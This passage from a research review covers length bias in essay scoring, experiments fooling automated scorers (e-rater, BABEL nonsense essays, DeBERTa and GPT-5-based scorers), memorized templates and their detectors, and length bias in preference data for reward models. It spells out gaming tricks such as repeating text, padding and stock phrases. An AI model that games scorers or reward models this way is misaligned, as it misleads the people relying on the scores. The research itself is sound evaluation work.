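| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees appeared to penalize length, giving longer essays lower scores. The researchers had expected the opposite, as two earlier experiments with teachers had found. Short essays outscored long ones by 0.84 points among the weak essays and by 0.19 among the others.

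The trouble is the reference score. Suppose ETS's raters add half a point to a long essay because of its length and nothing to a short one. A short essay that they scored 3 is then worth 3, but a long essay with the same score is worth only 2.5. A trainee with no bias at all would give the two essays 3 and 2.5, and would seem to penalize length by half a point. A trainee who added a quarter of a point for length would give the long essay 2.75 and would still seem to penalize it. Only a trainee who shared the experts' full bias would look neutral. In general,

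apparent effect of length = trainees' bonus for length − experts' bonus for length

The experiment measures the left-hand side, which was 2.70 − 3.11 = −0.41 points for long essays compared with short ones. That result fits equally well with unbiased trainees and experts who add 0.41 points for length, unbiased experts and trainees who subtract 0.41, or trainees who add 0.2 and experts who add 0.61. Fleckenstein and colleagues call this ambiguity the study's most important limitation.

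A fixed bonus for length cannot fully explain the results, because it would produce the same gap at every level of quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many language teachers see writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and that longer texts contain more of them. That would make a long, weak essay look especially bad. The selection of essays could also explain the pattern. Only 15 of the 437 long essays in the pool had a score of 2. If ETS's raters reward length, a long essay that still got a 2 probably had serious faults, and the trainees may have been responding to those.

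Random errors in the reference scores are an unlikely cause, since they would tend to have the opposite effect. Most long essays in the pool were good, so a long essay mistakenly scored 2 was more likely to deserve a higher score than a lower one.

### From trainee teachers to trained raters

Students who spell badly may also argue badly, so a correlation in examination records between marks for spelling and marks for argument could be entirely fair. In Jansen and colleagues' spelling experiments, the arguments were identical and the marks for them still differed, so the raters must have created part of the link. Fleckenstein and colleagues' second study lacks this advantage, because its long and short essays were different texts by different students, and only the reference score made them comparable.

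Most of the people in these experiments were trainee teachers, but the halo effect of spelling seems to occur in professional raters too. Jansen and colleagues cite two experiments, from 1984 and 1993, in which professional raters scored essays by second-language writers. Spelling errors lowered the scores on every dimension, including content.

Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices are less biased about length than highly trained experts. They conclude that experts are at least partly right to give credit for length, and that teachers would do well to give it too. This assumes that training removes bias, which is the point in doubt. If trainee raters have to match agreed scores that favor long essays, a trainee who gives no credit for length may fail to qualify. Training could then pass the bias on, which would fit the slightly stronger link between length and score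 among experienced raters.

The trainee teachers are not a neutral standard either. German students usually have about 90 minutes for an essay examination, so their teachers may not be impressed by 320 words, while a TOEFL rater knows that the writer had only 30 minutes. But the trainees and the experts had the same rubric, so their disagreement shows that reading it does not automatically lead raters to give credit for length. Finding out how much of the experts' credit goes to padding would require giving trained raters two versions of an essay like Ana's, one of them with Chloe's extra 150 words.

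## Attempts to fool essay-scoring software

It is hard to have one person score both an essay and a padded copy of it, because anyone who has read the first will recognize the second. Software avoids this problem, since a program can score thousands of essays and then score altered copies of them. Researchers have used this to study gaming, which is raising a score in ways that do not reflect the ability a test is supposed to measure.

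### Experts against e-rater

ETS tested its e-rater program years before it began using it on GRE essays in 2008. For *Stumping e-rater®* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, university students and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's methods, including the cue words it looked for. Each was asked to write one essay of each kind on each of two GRE prompts. Two trained readers scored the resulting 63 essays without knowing what each writer intended, and the researchers treated the average of the two scores as the score the essay deserved.

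The writers succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get a score that was too high, but in only 10 of 24 attempts to get one that was too low. In eight of the 26 successes, e-rater's score was at least two points above the readers' average on the six-point scale. In six others the gap was only half a point, which is small given that the readers themselves disagreed by a point or more on nearly half the essays.

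In the study, e-rater's scores correlated with those of the two readers at only 0.42 and 0.37, although the readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82. On ordinary GRE opinion essays, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that e-rater correlated with a human rater at 0.79, slightly more than two human raters did with each other. The tricks were probably responsible for much of this difference. The study had no sincere essays by the same people for comparison, so e-rater might have scored this group too high whatever they wrote. But that would have raised all the scores together without changing their order, so it would not explain the low correlations.

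The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. In a slightly less crude version, the writer reworded the first sentence of each copy, replaced a few key words and reordered the other sentences. Other writers succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. ETS later added filters to e-rater that flag essays that are too repetitive or share very little vocabulary with the prompt.

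### Swapped synonyms and repeated answers

A GRE candidate has only 30 minutes and no description of e-rater to consult, so a practical trick has to be simple, such as memorizing impressive synonyms to use in place of ordinary words. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated this on real GRE essays in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies*. According to the summary by Cahill and colleagues, software replaced up to 5% of an essay's words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

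This result fits a small benefit for every essay as well as it fits no benefit for most. E-rater presumably gave whole-number scores, because otherwise almost any substitution would have changed the score a little. If the synonyms added 0.15 points to every essay before rounding, about 15% of the essays would cross a rounding boundary and gain a full point, and the other 85% would show no change. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, also objects that replacing 5% of the words changes only ten words in a 200-word essay, and a determined candidate could memorize many more.

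Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, wanted testing programs to measure this kind of risk before they put a scoring program into use. The two were also among the inventors of an ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), which sets out a procedure. Software applies one gaming strategy to a large set of real answers, and the scoring program scores both versions of each. The average gain is called the score lift:

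lift = average of [score(altered answer) − score(original answer)]

The patent also covers combinations of strategies. A tester who tries two or three repetitions of an answer, and five or ten added words from the prompt, has eight variants to score: four with one strategy and four with both. With more strategies there are soon too many variants to score, so the patent proposes ways to search for the most effective combination without trying them all.

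The method assumes that the changes deserve no credit, so nobody has to score the altered answers by hand. This assumption is safe for repetition. The lift in scores is only an average, so a strategy that does nothing for most answers could still help a very weak one substantially.

Higgins and Heilman tried their approach on three open-source programs that had done well in a competition for scoring short answers. They lengthened the answers or added words from the prompt or general academic vocabulary. As Cahill and colleagues report, some of these simple changes had significant effects, and the three programs differed greatly in how easily they could be fooled. Higgins and Heilman also concluded that a program's design and settings are not enough to predict how vulnerable it is. This weakens the defense of e-rater that anyone can inspect its features, since the program would still need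 to be tested.

### The BABEL generator

Defenders of scoring software responded to studies like that of Powers and colleagues by arguing that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. Perelman writes on his web page *BABEL Generator* that he decided to test this claim using a computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL) over four weeks of weekly meetings. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater.

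A user enters up to three keywords, and the BABEL essay generator fills grammatical sentence patterns with long, rare words, some loosely related to the keywords. Its output for "snow" and "holidays" included the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The essays have paragraphs and transition phrases but no meaning. Perelman reports that they received high scores from all four scoring programs his team could access. Pearson, the publisher of a fifth, refused him access.

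For e-rater, the team paid to use an ETS practice website that scores GRE essays by computer alone. The GRE then had two writing tasks, and Perelman submitted nonsense for both. Of the 38 essays that received a score, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. His web page lists the length of each essay, which allows a comparison:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
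| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–899 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 900–999 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

BABEL normally writes about 500 words. To get longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Scores rose from mostly 4s for the short essays to mostly 5s and 6s for the long ones, which cannot reflect better content because all the essays were nonsense. There were few short essays, but e-rater's organization and development features would produce this pattern. A 39th essay, of 1,071 words, got a zero and a notice that it was too long to score.

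Perelman also gives an example of the opposite error, in which software scores good writing too low. Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, and it received only 2s and 3s. This is weaker evidence, since the speech was not an answer to an exam question.

Cahill and colleagues repeated the BABEL test at ETS on a far larger scale. They generated about a thousand BABEL essays for each of 100 prompts, 20 from each of five writing tasks: two from a graduate admission test, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English proficiency. They report a total of 106,239 essays in the text of their paper, but the counts they give for the five tasks add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater scored most of these essays 4 or 5, and none triggered the flags that ETS had added for repetitive or off-topic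 writing.

A 2016 version of the software added features for grammar, coherence and the use of source material. It gave more 3s on three of the tasks, but scores changed little on the teachers' test and not at all on the fifth task, which asks candidates to compare arguments from two sources. By Perelman's reading of the score charts, nearly all the nonsense essays on that task still received a 5. The software did worst on this task even though an essay that never mentions what the sources argue has plainly failed it.

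A person also scores each real GRE essay, and ETS usually discards e-rater's score when the two scores are far apart, so these attempts don't show that a candidate could have passed the GRE with nonsense. The risk is greater where software scores essays alone, as on the practice website.

### Why adding up features rewards nonsense

A simplified version of e-rater's formula, with invented numbers, shows what happens to a BABEL essay. Suppose that the average essay scores 3.5 and that there are five features, each measured in standard deviations above the average:

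| Feature | Weight | Good student essay | BABEL essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Development | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Freedom from errors | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Word length | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Word rarity | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Predicted score** | | **4.5** | **5.1** |

The student's essay gains 1.0 point over the average and the BABEL essay gains 1.6. The BABEL essay can score higher because the formula has no feature for whether an essay makes sense, so it doesn't penalize incoherence. The formula also gives the same credit for every further step along a feature, so if it rewards words slightly rarer than average, it rewards absurdly rare words even more. A human reader would become suspicious at some point, and would also refuse to let a large vocabulary make up for a missing argument, whereas the formula adds the features together, which lets any strength make up for any weakness.

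The weights came from a regression on essays by people who were trying to write well. Rare words were probably associated with better writing in those essays, but the sample included no essays like BABEL's to show where that relationship fails.

Cahill and colleagues showed that BABEL essays were far outside the normal range on some e-rater features. They compared the essays with ones that candidates had written in good faith, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two groups have identical distributions and 1 when their values do not overlap at all. The statistic was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on all five tasks and at least 0.97 for average word length. The general measure of grammaticality also separated the groups almost completely. The groups overlapped a great deal on spelling and punctuation (0.21 to 0.37), because BABEL, like good writers, makes few such mistakes.

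E-rater already computed values that distinguished nonsense from real essays almost perfectly. Its scoring formula could not use them to detect nonsense, because the score depends only on how high each value is, not on how unusual it is.

### The detector and Perelman's reply

Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a second program, a random forest, on the same features to recognize BABEL essays. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree classifies an essay by applying a series of tests, such as whether the vocabulary value is above a threshold, and the majority result becomes the forest's classification. Unlike a weighted sum, a random forest can treat an extreme value as a warning sign. They trained it on 165,070 essays, a little over half of them from BABEL, and it correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set. The good-faith essays had about the same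 range of e-rater scores as the BABEL essays, so the detector could not have identified BABEL essays just by their high scores.

In a test for false alarms on 434,656 real exam essays, the detector flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. That total comes from the paper's table. The abstract gives 76, which is the table's figure for only one of the five tasks. Human raters had given 89 of the 90 essays either a 1 or no valid score, and the other a 2.

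One of the flagged essays, about ways to control an invasive flatworm, calls the reading passage a "perusing entry" and is full of misspellings. It looks as if someone replaced the ordinary words of an existing text with fancier synonyms, a strategy close to the one Bejar and colleagues simulated, but the candidate may simply have had poor English.

Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an examination room. He built BABEL as a research tool to show that e-rater ignores meaning, and flagging its output does not fix that defect. He thinks the real danger is students who pad their essays and insert memorized rare words, and the detector "almost certainly" will not catch them.

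Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that no student is likely to produce such incoherent text, and that pure nonsense is easier to detect than nonsense mixed with reasonable prose. Their detector's perfect test result applies only to essays from one generator, which are very unlike anything people write. They still consider the detector useful for online practice tests, where no human is available.

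Another, more general measure does not depend on BABEL's particular habits. It represents words as numerical values learned from a large body of news text, with similar values for words with related meanings. The average similarity between all pairs of content words in an essay estimates how cohesive its vocabulary is. On four of the five tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive real ones. On the task with two sources, the average BABEL essay was less than one standard deviation below the average real essay, so any cut-off would either miss many nonsense essays or flag many honest candidates.

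Perelman is right about how narrow the detector is, but his own evidence also has a gap. BABEL's essays are nonsense in every sentence and use extreme vocabulary throughout, so their scores don't show that a normal essay with some padding and a few dozen rare words would gain much. The synonym experiment suggests that a small number of rare words adds little. His case is stronger for length, because the nonsense essays scored higher as they got longer. Neither side reported testing a series of ordinary essays with gradually more padding or rarer vocabulary. Singla and Shah (2020) partly did this with other leading essay scorers. When they modified up to 25% of an essay with unrelated content, the scores did not fall, and on average they rose.

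### Transformers and duplicated essays

Most recent scoring programs are built on transformers, a type of neural network that interprets each word in the light of the words around it. This should make them harder to fool with misplaced vocabulary. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested one such program at ETS. They trained DeBERTa, an openly available transformer, on 15,528 argumentative essays by school students with human scores from 1 to 6. On 10,356 other essays it agreed closely with the human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. Then they altered the test essays:

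| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Whole essay appears twice | +0.93 |
| Whole essay appears three times | +1.28 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Short paragraph of impressive nonsense added | −0.05 |
| Paragraphs in random order | −0.06 |
| Words in random order | −2.10 |

Repeating an essay's text, the trick that worked best on e-rater in 2001, still worked when Ravindran and Choi tried it. Doubling the text raised the scores of nearly 80% of the essays by at least one point. Tripling essays that people had scored 3 raised their scores by an average of 1.49 points. Essays that already had a 6 gained almost nothing because they had little room to rise.

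This result may also explain why Jeon and Strube's change made almost no difference to their large pretrained network. DeBERTa is the same general kind of network, and its scores rose steeply when only length changed, so their network could probably already detect length.

Ravindran and Choi point out that a testing company could catch exact duplication with a simple check. A writer who makes the same point three times in different words would be harder to catch. Ravindran and Choi did not test that kind of repetition, so it is uncertain how much of the score gain would remain.

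Ravindran and Choi consider the program fairly robust to fancy vocabulary, since the added words and the nonsense paragraph slightly lowered the scores. The large drop for scrambled words supports them to some extent, because it shows that the program depends on sensible word order. But the comparison with duplication is uneven, because their nonsense paragraph had only 26 words, while doubling a 400-word essay adds 400. If the program gave credit in proportion to length, 26 words would add about 0.06 points, and the observed loss of 0.05 is not far from that. The experiment also tried only one such paragraph, so it provides little evidence about how several paragraphs of fluent nonsense would affect scores.

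### A scorer built on GPT-5

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got a different result with a program of a different design, which scores a test of personal and professional skills. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and write what they would do. Language models from the GPT-5 family first judge whether the answer shows particular behaviors, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression formula then combines these judgments into a score from 1 to 5, with weights fitted to human ratings.

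Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, and added text to the end of each. The effect sizes are in standard deviations:

| Added text | Average words | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
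| A stock phrase | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplication lowered the scores. The second and third additions served as a control, showing that rescoring alone did not change the average. Duplication may have failed to raise scores because the program has no feature that counts words and a second copy of a suggestion is not a new suggestion.

The stock phrase, a promise to handle the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised scores by an average of 0.17 points. This gain is small, and part of it may be deserved, because the phrase gives some information about what the student would do. Some students may have gained more than the average, however. The spread of scores shrank from 1.17 to 1.02, more than with any other addition, which would happen if weak answers gained the most. Walsh and Ivan tested only one stock phrase, and they recommend more work on such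 phrases, alone and in combination.

They suggest that scorers based on large language models may overcome the tendency of older scorers to reward length, but their experiment differs too much from the DeBERTa one to establish that. Both work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test, and were evaluating their own system. The answers averaged 54 words, so even the doubled ones were shorter than most exam essays. The test was also meant to ignore writing ability. Random spelling errors had little effect until they reached about a third of all characters, and rewriting the answers in much simpler or more difficult English changed the scores only slightly. A writing test has to take some of these differences into account and give credit for developing an argument at length, which makes padding harder to distinguish from merit.

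In a final experiment, Walsh and Ivan paired each answer with the wrong question. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question concerned a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it concerned the same skill. A student with a prepared answer about collaboration could therefore expect some credit on any collaboration question, though less on average than for a relevant answer.

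## What test-takers did in real examinations

Candidates can't run BABEL in a supervised examination room, but they can memorize text beforehand. Memorizing whole essays helps only if a test has few topics. For tests with many topics, coaches and candidates use templates, which are nearly complete essays with gaps for the subject. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe how templates spread among people taking the Pearson Test of English (PTE) and how Pearson, the test's owner, tries to detect them.

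### How a template works

One template that Samant and colleagues found online has about 225 words of fixed text and four gaps. A candidate asked whether cities should close their centers to private cars could complete the essay by filling the gaps with eleven words: "cities should ban private cars", "a car ban", "cleaner air" and "ban".

The fixed text contains scholarly words such as "preponderant" and "aforementioned", varied sentence patterns, and discourse markers, which are words like "however" and "hence" that show how statements relate. The grammar is mostly correct because someone prepared the text without a time limit. The reasons it gives would suit almost any proposal, for example that the proposal will improve people's productivity, broaden their horizons and teach them perseverance. A program like e-rater would give credit for the text's length, structure and vocabulary, although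 the candidate composed almost none of it.

### Evidence that candidates use templates

For *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, Kim (2021) interviewed four Korean students about how they prepared for TOEFL. They described private cram schools, called hagwons, where teachers hand out formulaic model essays, correct students' writing and supply ideas for the essay task. According to a tutor's summary of the article, TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style*, a template might have 300 or 350 words, and the student adds 20 or 30 more.

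Four interviews cannot show how common this is, but examination records suggest it is not rare. Pearson had two people read each of 4,000 PTE responses for signs of a template. The first reader found them in 2,859 responses and the second in 2,835. Samant and colleagues do not explain how Pearson chose the responses, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the share among all candidates. ETS raters also found a great deal of "shell text" in GRE essays from China. Shell text is generic wording that could frame an essay on any topic.

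### Whether templates raise scores

Coaching companies advertise templates as a way to get high marks. PrepScholar's *The Best TOEFL Writing Templates for Any Prompt*, for example, says readers can earn a high TOEFL writing score by following a template, even if writing is not their strength. The students Kim interviewed also thought their preparation had worked, but they had practiced and received corrections as well as memorizing templates, so their scores might have risen without the templates.

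In the most direct test, reported in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) ran a program that detects shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays, then used the results to choose essays for rescoring. The new scores were lower than the original ones, which suggests that the original raters had been lenient, but there was no evidence that shell language had affected their scores. However, if both groups of raters gave the same undeserved credit for a smooth introduction, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

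ETS trains its raters to be neutral toward shell text and to look for original ideas beyond it, according to an ETS report quoted in another tutor's post, TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*. Some raters thought candidates used shell text cleverly to structure their own ideas better. Raters may find it hard to stay neutral, because a template provides the clear paragraphs and linking expressions that led trainee teachers to give higher marks for arguments in the experiment on organization.

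E-rater had no such training, and its scores for one country stood out. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, summarize a study they published in 2012, which found that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups of GRE candidates. The main exception was mainland China. On the opinion essay, or issue task, e-rater's average was 3.74 and the human average 3.29, according to Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, the collection that includes the summary. The same collection reports similar results for essays from 2009 and 2010:

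| Test center | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |

Bridgeman and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from coaching schools in mainland China, which encourage students to memorize large chunks of generic, correct English. A human rater can mark such text down as partly off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. Two findings support this explanation. Candidates in Taiwan share a language with those in mainland China, but their essays showed no such gap. The gap was smaller on the GRE's other task at the time, which asked candidates to criticize a particular argument and so left less room for generic text.

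Other evidence is harder to explain by memorization. In the 2009–10 data, essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, rarer words and higher organization scores. ETS experts reviewed 90 of the issue essays on which e-rater and human raters disagreed most, and concluded that e-rater penalized errors too lightly, gave too much weight to length and sometimes gave too little to content. A long, error-filled essay with no memorized text could therefore produce the same gap. The comparison with Taiwan also does not hold on TOEFL. The Hechinger Report recounts a 2012 study which found that e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL scores for Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as China. Memorized text probably explains part of the 0.45 points, since raters saw so much of it, but none of these studies measures how much.

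ETS used e-rater to check human scores on GRE essays, so an inflated e-rater score did not go directly into a candidate's result. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person scored the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, conclude that this rule prevented discrepancies between e-rater and human raters from harming candidates' scores.

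The rule can still allow some inflation, because it determines which essays go to a second rater. Suppose that a templated essay deserves a 3, but 30% of raters would give it a 4. If e-rater gives it a 4, a human score of 4 stands and a human score of 3 sends the essay to a second rater, so the final score averages about 3.4. If e-rater gives it a 3, a human score of 4 sends the essay to a second rater instead, and the average is about 3.2. The risk was greater on TOEFL, where ETS combined e-rater's score with the human score.

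### Detecting templates on the PTE

Pearson's detector, AuDITR ("automated detection of inauthentic, templated responses"), is designed to identify responses with a significant amount of templating. Samant and colleagues built it from 319 PTE responses, which experts had sorted into those with little or no templating, some, or a significant amount.

AuDITR works from a list of known templates. Staff cut each template into smaller pieces, so that a candidate who combines parts of several will still produce matches. The program compares short runs of words in the response with these pieces and with the exam question, allowing for small changes in wording. It then counts the words that match neither. For example, a candidate who adds 25 words to a 350-word template has written only about 7% of the essay. A random forest, the method ETS used to detect BABEL essays, classifies the response from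 these counts and percentages. Staff can add a new template to the list without retraining the program. If Pearson had instead trained a neural network on the essays themselves, the network would probably have learned the particular templates in its training data.

Samant and colleagues trained the program on 213 responses and tested it on the other 106. The experts had judged 55 of these 106 to be significantly templated. AuDITR flagged 32 responses, all of them among the 55. Its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was therefore 100%, and its recall (the share of templated responses it found) was 58%. Some of the 23 it missed used templates that were not on the list, and on others the experts had been stricter than the program.

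Pearson accepts low recall to keep precision high, because a missed template may leave one candidate with too high a score, while an honest candidate who is wrongly flagged can lose a university place or a visa. When tested, the program flagged none of the 51 responses without significant templating, but a sample that small is still compatible with a false-flag rate of nearly 6%. Precision also depends on how common templates are. If 5% of candidates relied on them and the program wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would correctly flag about 29 of every 1,000 responses and wrongly flag 19, so two in five flags would be mistakes.

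The human labels are also uncertain. The two people who read the 4,000 responses agreed on 77% of them, but given how often each reported a template, they would have agreed on about 59% by chance. Samant and colleagues observe that a rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt. The rater realizes that the first essay deserved the label only after seeing nearly the same wording several times.

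AuDITR runs alongside the scoring program to keep flagged responses from scoring higher than they deserve. Samant and colleagues do not disclose how much a flag lowers the score. Before setting the threshold for a flag, Pearson runs AuDITR on recent responses, and staff check a sample of the flagged responses for unfair penalties.

### How testing programs and candidates adapt

After Pearson released AuDITR, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Recent responses and social media posts showed that many candidates had switched to new templates. Users of online forums warned that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed a way to discover others automatically. Detections jumped after each update and then declined again. Samant and colleagues withhold the percentages and dates, so the speed of the decline is not public.

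They find some encouragement in coaches' recent advice. More online videos tell candidates that a template alone will not earn a high score, and that they must address the question, put more than single words into the gaps and avoid errors. Magoosh's *TOEFL Writing Templates*, a 2026 guide, offers ready-made phrases for TOEFL but warns that "templates can't think for you". Candidates who follow this advice will do more of the writing themselves, but their use of templates will be harder to detect, because every word they add lowers the share of the essay that matches a template. Detection rates alone therefore cannot show whether the scores have become more accurate.

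ETS uses a different method that needs no list. *AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that measures how similar TOEFL essays are to one another and passes suspicious ones to human experts. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for the speaking test, which ETS used on real TOEFL responses between November 2022 and March 2023. Software transcribes the recordings and compares each response with the question and with every other response. For 10,000 candidates, this takes about 50 million comparisons between responses per question. When two responses are too similar, the system flags both candidates, since they probably used the same template.

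A human expert reviews every flagged pair, and ETS then decides whether to release, hold, adjust or cancel the scores. This review protects honest candidates better than an automatic penalty would, but it takes more labor. The method can find a template that no investigator has seen before if at least two candidates use it. It would miss a template that a coach wrote for a single student, unless the response also repeated much of the question.

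Testing programs can also change the task. For the revised GRE, ETS wrote several sets of instructions for each topic to discourage general, memorized responses. One candidate might have to identify an argument's unstated assumptions, and another to explain what evidence would strengthen or weaken it. In a trial with 17,356 essays, e-rater agreed with human raters about as well as it had on the old tasks. But the trial did not show whether the new instructions reduced memorization, because the participants were volunteers writing an extra essay after their real test and had little reason to use a template.

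### Essays written by language models

A language model can write a polished essay for any topic, which makes a template unnecessary wherever candidates have access to one. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, studied how such essays score. They had ten models write 100 essays each on two GRE topics and asked for about 500 words. Professional GRE raters scored the 2,000 essays without knowing that a machine had written them, and e-rater scored them too. These are the averages for six of the models:

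| Model | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

For the other four models, the difference was just under 0.7 points. E-rater gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6, while the human raters gave 39% of them a 4 or lower. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and human raters may well give higher scores to essays from newer models, which would narrow the gap.

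Of the essays written by the 2023 version of Llama, human raters gave only 1.5% a 4 or higher, while e-rater gave 78.5% at least a 4. These essays also had the highest average on development, e-rater's measure of how long an essay's parts are. Because human raters scored them so low, this result fits Perelman's objection that a long paragraph is not the same as a developed idea. It fits less well with Zhong and colleagues' interpretation of the human-written essays' high development values as a sign of strong structure and coherence.

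Zhong and colleagues compared machine-written essays with 200 that GRE candidates wrote in 2021 to see where the machines had an advantage. The machine-written essays had fewer errors in mechanics and usage, and most of the models used longer words. The difference in grammar was small, and most of the models did worse than people on style, a feature that penalizes repeated words. GPT-4o's essays had about 12 structural parts of roughly 44 words each, while the candidates' essays had about eight parts of 73 words. This raised GPT-4o's value for organization.

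Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, attributes the inflated scores to how ETS fitted e-rater. In essays that people write unaided, good grammar and clear organization tend to accompany good reasoning, so a program can use them to predict it. A language model can produce grammatical, well-organized text whether or not the reasoning is good. Once every candidate can get nearly perfect grammar without effort, grammar no longer helps distinguish strong thinkers from weak ones, but the formula still gives the same credit for it. A candidate who writes unaided, reasons well and makes a few mistakes may score below one who submits a fluent but empty essay.

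Hao thinks this shows that AI has changed the assumptions behind e-rater, not that e-rater is flawed. The scores from mainland China suggest that those assumptions were already unsafe, because memorized text can also be polished without being well reasoned. Polish may also influence human raters, since better spelling alone raised the marks for arguments in Jansen and colleagues' experiments. The average human scores for the machine-written essays could therefore be somewhat too high as well, in which case the gap between the human and e-rater scores understates e-rater's error.

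Detecting AI-written essays could help where the rules forbid AI. Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's language features alone, and it distinguished GPT-4o's essays from human ones with 98.8% accuracy. They expect accuracy to fall when a person revises the AI's text or mixes in their own writing. Hao adds that detectors will need regular updates as new models appear, much as Pearson's list of templates does.

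Hao also wants scoring programs to put less weight on surface language and more on evidence and reasoning. That would suit a test of analytical writing such as the GRE, but a test of English as a foreign language should also measure correct grammar. Giving grammar less weight would make that test's scores less accurate for candidates who wrote unaided, so it depends more on keeping AI out of the examination.

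## Length and formatting in preference datasets and public votes

The simplest way to check whether length affects preference labels is to measure how often the longer answer wins. If length were unrelated to the choice, the longer answer would win about 50% of the time.

### How often the longer answer wins

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports this figure for three widely used datasets with human labels. HH-RLHF contains hired workers' comparisons of replies from an Anthropic AI assistant, WebGPT contains comparisons of OpenAI models' long answers to general questions, and SHP takes its labels from votes on Reddit comments. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports the figure for an early set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Exploring the Limits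 of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a dataset in which an AI judge ranked answers from many models.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Votes on Reddit comments | 67% |
| Early Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | Hired workers | 61% |
| WebGPT | Hired workers | 59% |
| olmo2-1b-prefmix | AI judge | 55% |

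As a rough comparison, the correlation of 0.62 between word count and score in the SAT essays means that the longer of two essays gets the higher score about 71% of the time, if word counts and scores are both normally distributed. Length therefore predicts preference labels less well than it predicted SAT scores, though the gap is small for SHP and the early Arena votes. Some of the gap may come from noisier labels, since an SAT score combined the judgments of two trained raters and an Arena vote is one visitor's choice.

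Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the Arena voters 65% of the time. On the same votes, *BLEUBERI* tested two reward models that ranked 4th and 11th on a standard benchmark, and they agreed with the voters 76.7% and 77.6% of the time. Choosing by length alone therefore achieves more than half of the reward models' improvement over guessing.

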